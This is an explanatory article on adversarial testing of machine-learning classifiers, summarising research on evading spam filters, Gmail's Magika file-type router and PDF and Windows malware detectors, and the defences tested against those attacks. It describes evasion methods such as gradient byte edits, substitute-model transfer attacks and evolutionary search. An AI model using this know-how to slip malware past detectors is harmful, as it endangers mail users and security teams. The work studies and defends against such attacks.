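# Adversarial testing of machine-learning classifiers and detectors in production

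## How deployed classifiers work and how they are attacked

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns a label, a score or a rank. Mail services use classifiers to keep spam out of inboxes, antivirus products use them to detect harmful files, banks use them to flag suspicious payments, and some cars use them to read road signs. Most classifiers contain a machine-learning model, which a learning algorithm has fitted to many past examples. They are non-generative, meaning they do not produce text, pictures or actions.

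Many of the people whose inputs reach a classifier would benefit from a wrong answer. Spammers, malware authors and card thieves all want their inputs labelled "legitimate". An adversarial input is one built or altered to make a model misclassify it. Adversarial testing means making such inputs to find out how often they succeed. When an owner authorises people or programs to act as the attacker, practitioners call this red teaming.

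### From input to decision

Before a model can classify an email, software turns the message into features, a list of numbers such as how often each word occurs. The model combines the features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes the general form, in which a function g takes the features x and returns a number, and the classifier labels the input legitimate if g(x) is below zero and malicious otherwise. The classifier's owner can set a threshold other than zero, depending on which mistakes do more harm.

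Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a system catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) ran a statistical spam filter over 10,075 of his own messages. The filter caught 99.80% of the 3,417 spam messages and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the 6,658 others, or about seven spam messages missed and four legitimate messages wrongly flagged. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more spam but also wrongly flag more legitimate messages. Neither rate measures how well the filter works once a spammer starts to study it.

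*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the model in production as one part of a longer pipeline. Preprocessing comes before the model, and further steps turn its output into an action. Some inputs never reach a model. A network-intrusion system, for example, may send traffic that matches a known signature down a separate path. At Facebook, a spammer's post has to pass four layers. The first screens for scripts and bots, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that ordinary users do not show. Only the fourth classifies content such as nudity or hate speech. The system then responds with a ban, a removal or a puzzle for the user to solve, or it waits. In other systems, human analysts review the cases where the model's score is unclear.

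### Evasion, poisoning and the threat model

Evasion means getting a harmful input past a trained detector in use. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it makes mistakes later.

Graham-Cumming measured a poisoning attack on the filter described above. The filter retrained itself on every message it classified, and it scored each word partly by the share of known spam that contained it. He sent it decoys, each with the header of a real spam message and one random eight-letter word as its body. The filter labelled the decoys as spam and retrained on them, so the usual spam words appeared in a smaller share of known spam and each counted for less. After 341,700 decoys, recall had dropped to about 97% and 101 real spam messages had got through. The attack needed about 3,400 decoys for each real message delivered, and he judged it impractical.

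Attackers can also poison a filter's training data to make it block legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming describes an experiment at Dalhousie University in which researchers added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, and in one test the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%. This kind of attack makes the filter so unreliable that people stop using it, though the attack itself delivers no spam.

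Because attackers' aims differ this much, a test needs a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, explains these four parts.

- **Goal.** The attacker may want one harmful input to slip through while everything else works normally, or to spoil the service for honest users, or to extract private information.
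- **Knowledge.** This covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters. A white-box attack uses the model's internals and a black-box attack does without them.
- **Capabilities.** These are the data the attacker can change, and the limits on changing them.
- **Strategy.** This is how the attacker picks the best manipulation, given the rest.

To evade a classifier, the attacker starts from a harmful input x⁰ and looks for the x that minimizes g(x) while keeping the distance d(x, x⁰) within d_max. This limit is the largest change the attacker can accept.

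### A filter with three words

Suppose a spam filter counts only three words. It gives "prize" a weight of +2.0, "click" +1.5 and "meeting" −1.2, because "meeting" appeared mostly in legitimate messages in its training data. It adds the weights and blocks any message that scores above 1.0.

A message with "prize" and "click" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. Adding the word "meeting" at the bottom lowers the score to 2.3, and adding it again lowers the score to 1.1, which is still too high. A third "meeting" lowers it to −0.1, and the message goes through with the prize and link still in it. Paul Graham, an early advocate of such filters, noted in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that a spammer can only add good words or use fewer bad ones. Here, removing "click" would lower the score only to 2.0, so the spammer would lose the link and the filter would still block the message.

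The spammer used the gradient, which lists how much the score changes when each feature increases by one. For this filter, the gradient is the weights, (2.0, 1.5, −1.2). An attacker can use it to find the most effective change, which in a linear model like this one is the same for every message. When Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear detector, their program raised one feature until it reached its upper limit, then moved on to the next most useful one.

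In a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point. The attacker computes it at the current input, takes a small step that lowers the score, and repeats this until the budget runs out. This can stall. Some neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked looked robust at first only because their score was almost flat around most malicious samples, which left the attack with no slope to follow. When they added a term that pulled each sample towards known legitimate ones, evasion became much more likely.

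Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the procedure down to a single step. Their fast gradient sign method changes an image by

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J measures the model's error on the correct label, ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels, and ε is the most that any pixel may move. Every pixel moves by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the error.

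Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. In a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction that pushes the score the same way shifts the total by ε × m × n. If the weights are 0.1 and each input changes by 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 with ten inputs and by 1.0 with a thousand. Images often have many thousands of inputs. On handwritten digits, changing the pixels this way, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, raised the error of a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

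The direction of a change to an input matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still got 51% right. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, but computed to make the classifier fail, reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Attacks without the weights

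Outsiders can seldom see a production model's weights. In a query attack, the attacker instead submits an input, observes how the system responds, and uses the response to improve the next input.

If the three-word filter returned its scores, the spammer could find a word's weight with one comparison. The message scores 3.5 without "meeting" and 2.3 with it, so the word's weight is −1.2. He could find every weight in a linear model with one baseline query and one more query per word. If the filter returns only "blocked" or "delivered", he has to do slightly more work. He takes the message that scored 1.1, just above the blocking threshold, and adds each candidate word to it separately. Any word with a weight of −0.1 or lower gets the message delivered. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the general problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. They studied it because earlier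 work had unrealistically assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly.

Graham-Cumming carried out an attack of this kind in 2004. Adding random words without feedback got 0.04% of his test spams delivered. He then put a remote image in each message, which showed him when a message had been delivered and opened, and trained a second filter on which words appeared in the messages that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past the filter. He called the attack impractical, and it fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

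A transfer attack needs even less contact with the target. The attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model, uses the substitute's gradients to craft an input, and sends that input to the real system. This can work because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files using substitutes trained on 100 samples, a fifth of the number used to train the targets. They evaded detection only slightly less often than they did with full knowledge of the targets.

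Transfer between models is far from certain. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits until one model misread all of them, then gave the same images to five other models, which misread between 2% and 87.1% of them, depending on the pair of models. The highest rates came from pairs of simple linear models. Networks with two hidden layers misread at most 48.1% of the images altered to fool another model. An attacker who can easily try many inputs will accept a far lower success rate than that, but one who risks arrest at each attempt may not.

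A black-box attacker still knows something about the target. As Biggio and Roli point out, anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for and has some idea of what it measures. Without that idea, the attacker would waste effort on changes that have no effect, such as adding code that never executes when the detector only analyzes what a program does when it runs.

### The object behind the numbers

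A gradient describes changes to features, but an attacker has to change a real file, message or payment. Researchers call the world of these real objects the problem space. For the spam filter, the change is easy to make, since anyone can type "meeting" three times. Program files are harder to change because deleting instructions to lower a score may stop the file from running. Malware authors therefore tend to add material instead, such as code that never executes. Mathematically, this adds the condition x⁰ ≤ x, which means that no feature may fall below its original value.

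An attacker may find feature values that would evade the model but not know how to build a file that produces them. Biggio and colleagues note that it is easy to build a file with chosen keyword counts but hard to do the same for features based on short overlapping strings, and that adding content to a file can change several features at once. Testers who edit only the feature values can therefore count successes that no real attacker could reproduce.

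Attackers who want money are also limited by the need to profit. A thief with a stolen card can vary the amount, time and shop, but the purchase must still be worth making. Cutting a $900 purchase to $9 may make it look ordinary, but it also cuts the thief's gain to $9. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalizes this rule, using spam as its example. The attacker alters an input only if the gain from getting it past the classifier exceeds the cost of the cheapest change that works.

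Suppose each added word reduces the spammer's gain by one unit, through lost sales or extra effort, and a delivered message earns him four units. Adding three copies of "meeting" is then worthwhile. If the filter's owner weakened that word's weight to −0.5, the message would need five copies and the spammer would give up. Early defences did something similar by spreading weight more evenly across words, so that spammers had to change more of them. But weakening the weight of "meeting" also gives legitimate mail about meetings less credit, so the filter blocks more of it.

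### Open, closed and invisible systems

How much of this an attacker can attempt depends on how much of the system he can see. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public, as with the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. A closed system is proprietary. Users can submit inputs and read the outputs, sometimes for a fee or up to a limit, but they cannot inspect its internal workings. In an invisible system the outputs are hidden too, so the people whose behaviour it uses as input may not learn whether anything happened, when, or why.

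A spammer attacking an open version of the three-word filter can read the value −1.2 in the code. If the filter is closed, he buys an account and runs queries. If it is invisible, he sends his mail and either hears nothing or finds his account suspended days later without knowing which message or layer was responsible. Facebook's funnel is invisible in this sense, and it may even respond differently to the same post at different times.

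Hiding a classifier's decisions deprives query attacks of the feedback they need, but attackers can still use transfer attacks or guess. The decisions can also leak. In Graham-Cumming's experiment, a remote image in the emails let him learn which ones had passed the filter, even though the filter was not designed to report this to the sender.

### From spam to a research field

Biggio and Roli date the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004, not 2014 as is commonly believed, and mention even earlier experiments in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fingers made of plastic-like material. In August 2003, Graham reported that spammers' tricks were still failing and that his filter caught over 99.7% of spam. Within about a year, Graham-Cumming had presented his feedback attack at a conference at MIT, and Dalvi and colleagues had described classification as a game between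 a classifier and an adversary, each with costs and gains.

Dalvi and colleagues also separated their problem from concept drift, which is change over time in the data a model sees, whether or not an attacker causes it. Learning methods that cope with drift do not account for changes that depend on the classifier itself, such as those a spammer makes in response to each new filter. Their game assumed that each side knew all the other's parameters, which was a large simplification. A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped this assumption in their work on reverse engineering classifiers.

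By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and some hoped that nonlinear ones would resist attack. In 2013 one team reported that its most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. But the same year, Biggio and colleagues showed that a gradient attack could evade nonlinear classifiers too.

Szegedy and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change r that would make a network give the image x + r a label of their choosing. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected to see objects or backgrounds change visibly. Instead, the altered photographs looked untouched, yet a leading network of the time labelled them as ostriches. The team named such inputs "adversarial examples".

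Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are too linear, rather than extremely nonlinear as earlier explanations had proposed. Their evidence was a method that generates adversarial inputs in one step. The method also required little enough computation to use in training. Training on these inputs reduced a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the classifier was still highly confident when it was wrong.

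Research then grew quickly. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in the two years before their survey, and by 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues put the number in the thousands. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the same phenomenon and credits Szegedy's group with first observing it, which is the usual account for image networks. That account leaves out the attacks on spam filters, where attackers didn't need to make their changes invisible.

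### What a sound test specifies

Research on evasion often looks for the smallest change that flips a label, a habit taken from work on images. Biggio and Roli regard this as the main misconception about evasion. A small change shows that a model is sensitive, but a real attacker will use the whole budget to get as far past the threshold as possible. If the threshold is 1.0, a spam email that scores 0.9 will be caught once the owner lowers the threshold slightly, while one that scores −0.1 will still get through.

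The test should start from a specific attacker goal, such as "deliver a message with a working link" rather than "fool the filter," which is too vague. The attack success rate is then the share of attempted adversarial inputs that achieve that goal.

Descriptions of an attacker's access need to be equally precise. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers used "white-box" both for attackers who have the training data and for attackers who don't. They ask researchers to state what the attacker knows about each component of the system, what he can read or alter, and whether he gets back a label or a score.

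An attacker's budget covers the amount of change to the input, the number of queries and the human labour. Biggio and Roli recommend testing with attacks of increasing strength and plotting the results as a curve. For the example message, the attack fails with two added words and succeeds with three, so a single test at two would have been falsely reassuring. Query counts alone can also mislead. In an evasion contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning team of two people used 320 queries and took 42 days, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and took 12 days.

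The attack must also suit the defence. The 0.025% result came from an attack suited to linear detectors, so it gave little evidence of what a nonlinear detector could withstand. Distillation, a later defence for neural networks, hid the gradients that attackers relied on, but attackers defeated it by computing gradients on a substitute model.

Finally, a tester can count success at the level of the model or the system. Model-level success means fooling the model alone, while system-level success means achieving the harmful result against the whole product. The difference matters a great deal for sign recognition in cars. On Facebook, an attacker who can get a post past the content classifier still achieves nothing if the account layer has already stopped the sender. An attack can also succeed against the system without fooling the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on an object-recognition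 system in which the preprocessing step turned a doctored picture into a picture of something else. The model correctly labelled the picture it received, so a test of the model alone would have recorded no failure.

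## Gmail's file-type classifier and the malware scanners behind it

Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type, which determines which malware scanners examine it. Magika does not look for malware itself, but a malicious file can get through if Magika mistakes its type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika on its own and then Gmail as a whole, with the Gmail team's permission. All ten authors did the work at Google or Google DeepMind, and seven of them had helped to build Magika.

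### Three stages of scanning

Gmail scans more than 300 billion attachments a week, according to *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free* (Bursztein, 2023). Running the most thorough scanners on every attachment would take too long and cost too much, so Gmail works in three stages. A fast signature scan first compares the file with patterns from known malware. If it finds no match, a router identifies the file's type and sends the file to one or more specialised scanners. A PDF, for example, goes to a scanner that looks for the kinds of malware hidden in PDFs.

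Signatures do little against new files, and attackers constantly change their files. Bursztein reported that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next. Detection therefore depends heavily on the specialised scanners. In 2021, Gmail's AI document scanner alone flagged about 36% of the malicious Office files that Gmail detected. It flagged another 52% along with other scanners, and only the others flagged the remaining 12%.

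If a router had sent none of those files to the document scanner, Gmail could have missed about a third of them. The other scanners would still have caught many of the rest. Gmail combines the results of several scanners and sometimes uses a sandbox, an isolated environment where a suspicious file can do no damage.

### What Magika reads

Google announced the public release of its Magika model in *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024) and said it was already using the model to route files from Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing. Older tools identify file types with handwritten patterns, which break easily. In *Magika* (2024), Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues give the example of a widely used Unix program that labelled a piece of JavaScript as plain text because the code had spaces around an equals sign.

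Magika's developers trained it on 24 million files of 113 types, and it identified about 99% of their test files correctly. They estimate that in Gmail it sends Office scanners several million files a day that the older methods would not have sent.

Magika takes less than six milliseconds per file on a single processor when it handles files in bulk. To work that fast, it reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. That is about 0.05% of a three-megabyte file. A neural network takes these bytes as input and returns a probability for each file type. If no type reaches its confidence threshold, Magika returns a generic label, either "text" or "unknown".

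An attacker only has to make the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads look like another type of file, and can leave the harmful part of the file unchanged.

Fratantonio and colleagues warned when they described the model that anyone could use its public weights to compute small changes that would make it misclassify files, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Gmail still added Magika alongside its existing type detectors because it was more accurate on many important file types. Gmail's security came to depend on Magika's classification for those types.

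### Why the router is an easier target

To fool a specialised scanner, a malware author has to disguise what the file does, which can take a lot of work. It is easier to disguise only the file's type, so that the router sends it to the wrong scanner. The harmful code can stay the same, because a scanner built for Windows programs is poorly equipped to recognise it inside a PDF.

Attackers could exploit this step long before it used a neural network. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov described "chameleon" attacks, in which a file looks like one type to the scanner and another to the victim's computer. Using these and attacks on how scanners read a file's internal structure, they found 45 ways to evade detection. All 36 antivirus scanners they tested failed against some of them, even though the viruses were basic ones whose exact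 code was in the scanners' databases. Three of the attacks also got past the scanner Gmail used at the time, though they did not know which scanner it was.

Criminals and state-backed hackers use similar tricks. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, searched public threat reports for polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats, and found 15 attacks that relied on them, including one linked to the North Korean group Lazarus. They also cite a test in which four commercial security tools detected none of 199 malicious files that were both a picture and a Java program. Koch and colleagues suspect that the tools treated the files as pictures and never examined the Java code, but they could not confirm this.

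Attackers also disguise files in simpler ways, such as editing the opening bytes or the extension to get past validation checks. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes this under *Masquerading*.

Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers seldom compute gradients because easier methods usually exist. Nasr and colleagues offer Magika as an exception because it is an ordinary neural network with public weights, so standard attacks work on it with little adaptation, while disguising malware from a specialised scanner takes a different kind of expertise. That comparison leaves out polyglots, which are files valid as more than one type and can be made without gradients. Magika returns a single type for each file, and its developers left polyglots to future work. Nasr and colleagues did not test polyglots against Magika, so a gradient attack may not be the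 easiest way past it either.

### How the search finds influential bytes

Nasr and colleagues adapted a method that other researchers had designed to attack language models. An attack on an image can adjust pixels in small steps, using the classifier's gradient to choose the direction. Bytes are harder to adjust this way because each must be a whole number, and neighbouring values can mean quite different things to a program that reads the file.

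The method therefore uses the gradient only to choose the positions where a change seems most likely to increase the model's error. It tries other values there, runs each altered file through the model to measure the actual error, keeps the best change, and repeats. There are 391,680 ways to change one of the 1,536 bytes, and using the gradient lets the attacker skip most of them.

The team tested the attack on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types. At first, the search could change any byte, even if the file would no longer open. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify about 90% of the files. For more than half of the binary files, such as programs and pictures, fewer than three bytes were enough. Five bytes are a tiny part of most files but about 0.3% of what Magika reads, a proportion the team considers typical of attacks on other kinds of model.

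Many of those altered files would have been useless to an attacker. Most PDFs must begin with certain characters, and without them the victim's computer may fail to identify which program should open the file. Some bytes record the length or position of other parts of the file, so changing them can stop the file from opening.

The team repeated the attack on seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, Linux programs and JavaScript. This time they changed only bytes that have no effect on how the file works, such as those in comments and descriptive fields. With 13 bytes changed, the attack succeeded on 90% of the files, and with no limit on the number of bytes, it succeeded on all of them. Office files needed the most changes.

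These rates measure errors in identifying file types, and most of the files were probably harmless. The test files came from Magika's dataset, which Fratantonio and colleagues drew from GitHub and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. They left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus product had flagged. Magika does not judge whether a file is harmful, so malicious files may well have given similar results. But the Gmail test was the only one in which Nasr and colleagues confirmed that the altered malware still worked.

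The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment, and most common binary formats let an attacker change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 without affecting what the file does, so an attack that needed to change 200 bytes would be almost as practical as one that needed to change 13. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and use the count mainly to compare defences.

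### One PDF through Gmail

The team then tried to get malware through Gmail. They suspected that Gmail ran the same model Google had published, and confirmed it by sending sample files and checking that Gmail treated them as the public version would. They could therefore use the public weights to plan their attack.

Gmail had other protections besides Magika. It immediately rejected any file whose name ended in ".exe". It also appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika returned, so a malicious PDF that kept its extension would still have reached the right scanner.

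The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so the signature scan was unlikely to stop it. They removed the extension and altered the file so that neither Magika nor the older type detectors would recognise it as a PDF. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

The missing extension makes the attack less useful. The delivered file opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can choose a program from a file's contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension, and some people would hesitate to open a file without one.

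The attack succeeded against Gmail as a whole, but with only one chosen file. The 90% success rate that Nasr and colleagues report is for Magika alone, in tests on seven formats. Their abstract gives that rate in the same sentence as the delivery of malware through Gmail, so a reader could easily conclude that 90% of their malware got through. Nobody has published a success rate for Gmail as a whole.

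The paper also does not report how Gmail handled the same PDF with its extension removed and nothing else changed. If Gmail had blocked that version, it would be clear that the altered bytes made the difference. Without that result, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from fooling the type detectors and how much from choosing a PDF that few scanners recognised.

### Defences that more substitutes can overcome

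Gmail could respond by switching to a version of Magika with private weights, so the researchers tested that case. They assumed an attacker who lacked those weights but knew the architecture and training method and could collect similar files. Such an attacker could train substitute models and use them to attempt a transfer attack. The researchers gathered about 20 million files and trained substitutes.

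The simplest defence is to retrain the same model with a different seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. An attack that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time when it was built on one substitute model, compared with 90% when the attacker had the real weights.

The attacker can recover by training several substitutes with different seeds and searching for changes that fool all of them. Such changes are more likely to fool the private model too. Adding even one substitute made the attack clearly more effective, and with many it became nearly as effective as an attack using the real weights. Training a few substitutes would not take much compute, since Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original Magika on a single graphics card in just under seven days.

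Changing the network's architecture had a similar effect. An attacker with one substitute model had to alter more bytes, but did better after training substitutes with various architectures.

Gmail could also keep secret which parts of a file the model reads. To test this, the researchers moved the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes and changed their lengths, keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. Attacks built with a single substitute model then succeeded much less often. But when the researchers trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each based on a separate guess at the positions, the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker could reach that rate with less computing by sending test files and using the system's responses to narrow down the positions.

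Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used on images, instead made the model less accurate on ordinary files. When the team trained a private model on files with up to ten altered bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%. With up to 15 altered bytes, it fell below 90%. If Gmail's attachments resembled the test files, a loss of two percentage points would mean about six billion more misidentified attachments a week. Attacks that altered more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time.

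The team also tried changing the public model instead of the private one. They trained it further so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, which would mislead anyone who used them to plan an attack. This hardly affected accuracy, and it worked against attackers who relied only on the public model. But attacks worked again when the attacker applied the same training to enough substitute models of his own.

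### The defence Gmail deployed

Google's defence in Gmail scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the model. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common method of encrypting data with a secret key. AES mixes data in 16-byte blocks over ten or more rounds. The defence divides Magika's 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks and applies a single round to each. The private model learns to identify file types from the scrambled bytes.

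Suppose an attacker finds that changing one byte from 40 to 41 makes his substitute model misclassify a PDF as a picture. Gmail's scrambling turns that edit into a different set of changes, which depend on a secret key. The attacker can train his substitute on scrambled bytes too, but he has to guess the key, so the edit still affects his model differently from Gmail's.

The private model can still classify files because the same 16 bytes always produce the same scrambled block under a given key. PDFs that begin with the same bytes will therefore still match at the start after scrambling. More rounds of scrambling would hide these patterns more thoroughly, but they made the model significantly less accurate. Making the scrambling of each block depend on the previous block also significantly reduced accuracy.

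To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 substitutes with different keys and seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them. The attack succeeded 20% of the time with 50 bytes altered. Training all the substitutes on a single graphics card would take almost ten years if each took as long as the original Magika. Some of these successes may not have depended on the substitutes, since altering many bytes at random can also make the defended model fail.

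One round adds less than a microsecond to Magika's processing time per file. Nasr and colleagues say it does not heavily affect accuracy, though they show the loss only in a graph.

The 20% figure applies to transfer attacks that alter 50 bytes, but an attacker may be able to alter hundreds and may not need substitute models. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attacking the private model directly, by using its responses to improve a file, can work better than relying on transfer. Gmail reveals at least some information of this kind, because anyone can email themselves a file and see whether it arrives.

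The researchers wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, but they did not claim to have solved the problem. They tested only Magika, not the scanners behind it, so their results do not show which part is weakest now. They say that none of the attacks in the paper still work on Gmail.

### Should Google have published the model?

Publishing Magika gave attackers the exact weights Gmail was using. A malware author could have tested changes on his own computer as often as he liked and contacted Gmail only to send the finished file. If Gmail had used a separately trained private model, an attacker who changed ten bytes and tested against one substitute model would have succeeded 35% of the time instead of 90%. Nasr and colleagues do not report that any criminal used the public weights this way, though such an attack would have been hard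 to notice.

They nevertheless defend the decision to publish, arguing that open models let researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Their own study is a weak example of this, and a discovery by an outside group would have been a stronger one. All of them worked at Google at the time, so the company could have given them the weights privately. They also needed the Gmail team's cooperation to test the production system and install the defence.

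A better argument for openness is that secrecy would not have protected Gmail for long. Jana and Shmatikov called secrecy "a weak defense" after finding dozens of flaws, many with an automated tool, in commercial scanners whose source code they had never seen. The attacks with many substitute models also support this argument, although those attackers knew Magika's architecture and training method. Good substitutes would have been harder to build if Google had kept these secret too, but Nasr and colleagues did not test an attacker without that knowledge.

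Google published one model and deployed another in Gmail. This follows the usual practice in cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. Nasr and colleagues argue that the public model no longer gives attackers any advantage against Gmail. They released the defence code but withheld the attack code, which universities can request.

Gmail's private model does not protect the other organisations that use Magika. Google's *Magika* project page lists VirusTotal and the malware-tracking service abuse.ch among them. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), published about a month after the study, reported more than a million downloads a month and support for over 200 file types, but did not mention adversarial attacks. An organisation that uses the public version to decide which files to scan is in the position Gmail was in before the study, because attackers have the model's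 exact weights. It could train a private version with its own key, but it would first have to collect millions of files, since Google has not released its training data.

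## Antivirus and endpoint malware detectors

Antivirus products detect harmful files. Many companies also run endpoint detection and response software, which records what programs do on each computer so that security staff can investigate. Both kinds of product now combine signatures of known malware with machine-learning models. These models classify files as malicious or benign, whereas Gmail's router only identifies a file's type.

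Most published attacks target static models, which examine a file without running it, using properties such as its size, the layout of its sections and the operating-system functions it uses. Static models are quick enough to check every file, while dynamic analysis takes longer because it runs the file in a sandbox and watches its behaviour. But many of the properties static models use have little to do with the harm a file causes, so a malware author can often change them without affecting what the program does.

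Researchers have mostly attacked models that they trained themselves or downloaded. These models are free, return a score and do not change from day to day. A commercial product combines its model with signatures, behaviour monitoring and staff who respond to new attacks. Reported success rates range from about 2% to 100%, and they are hard to interpret unless the reader knows which kind of target the researchers attacked.

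### PDFrate and the value of knowing the features

Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) reported an attack on PDFrate, an online research system that let anyone upload a PDF and get a score for how likely it was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on different random samples of the data. The score was the share of its 1,000 trees that voted "malicious". The trees used 202 features, including the file's size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name.

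To save time, PDFrate searched the raw bytes for patterns instead of parsing the document as a PDF viewer does. An attacker could therefore insert text that viewers ignore but PDFrate counts. PDFrate's developers had documented 135 of its features, and Šrndić and Laskov found ways to alter 68 of them. They could set about half of these freely and could only increase the rest.

They compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. All of the attackers knew the documented features, and some also had PDFrate's training data, its learning algorithm, or both. None had the trained model or used PDFrate's answers to improve a file. The attackers prepared their files on their own computers and uploaded only the finished versions.

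One method, mimicry, copied a harmless PDF's feature values into a malicious PDF as far as possible. The researchers tried 30 harmless PDFs for each malicious file and uploaded the version that did best against a substitute model. They also used Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack. A random forest has no gradient to follow, so they ran this attack on a different kind of model and relied on it transferring to the random forest.

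Researchers tested PDFrate, a machine-learning detector of malicious PDFs, on 100 malicious files from its own training data, which should have made evasion harder. Before the attack, 97 of the files received a maliciousness score of 100%. Afterwards, the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on the method and the attacker's knowledge. With a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed as benign in every case but one. The researchers used a separate detector to check that the altered files were still malicious.

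Extra knowledge helped attackers less than expected. An attacker who knew only the features could lower PDFrate's median score to about 33%, and one who also had the training data and the algorithm lowered it to 28%. Keeping the training data secret would have given PDFrate little protection once its features were public.

The attacker predicted PDFrate's scores more accurately with its real training data. A substitute random forest trained on other files gave one set of altered PDFs a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave the same files 37%. When the substitute used PDFrate's training data, the two scores were 29% and 28%. Measuring success only on a substitute can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it is.

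PDFrate's developers had proposed defending the detector by adding examples of an expected attack to its training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked against that exact attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

The attack that PDFrate's developers had prepared for was also unrealistic. It changed the values of PDFrate's most important features and worked well when the tester edited only the numbers. When Šrndić and Laskov built real PDFs with those values, the changes interfered with one another and the attack had almost no effect. A longer author name, for example, makes the file larger and moves everything that comes after it.

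### Evolving a file until it passes

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) assumed an attacker with less knowledge but much more feedback. The attacker had only a rough idea of the features and knew nothing about the algorithm, but could submit any number of files and see each one's score.

The program used genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution. It made random changes to a malicious PDF, submitted the variants to the classifier, kept the most promising and changed those again. A separate test ran each variant to check that it still behaved maliciously, and the program discarded any that did not. When a series of changes worked on one file, the program tried the same series on others.

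The search found an evasive version of each of the 500 malicious files for both detectors. One detector was a copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built for research, not the live service. The other was Hidost, which was designed to resist evasion. Its developers had reported that the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack" raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Xu and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated attackers by assuming they could only add material to a file.

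The attacker in this study had unlimited attempts, received a numerical score, and faced a detector that never changed in response. These conditions are realistic for someone with a private copy of the detector. An attacker can buy an endpoint product and test files against it, but the product will usually give a verdict without a score, and it may send a suspicious file to the vendor. Xu and colleagues also had to exclude PDFs that their software could not take apart and rebuild in working order.

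### From research models to commercial scanners

Research on Windows programs has centred on EMBER, a public collection of features from 1.1 million files that comes with a ready-made classifier. In its developers' tests, an early version of the classifier detected over 98% of malware while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless files.

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a program that learned to alter Windows malware to get it past a classifier. The program tried changes that should leave the malware working, received a reward when a file evaded detection, and gradually used the rewarded changes more often. Košťál and Jureček (2026) review this program and several later ones in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. The 2018 program evaded its target between 10% and 24% of the time, only about two percentage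 points more often than random changes did.

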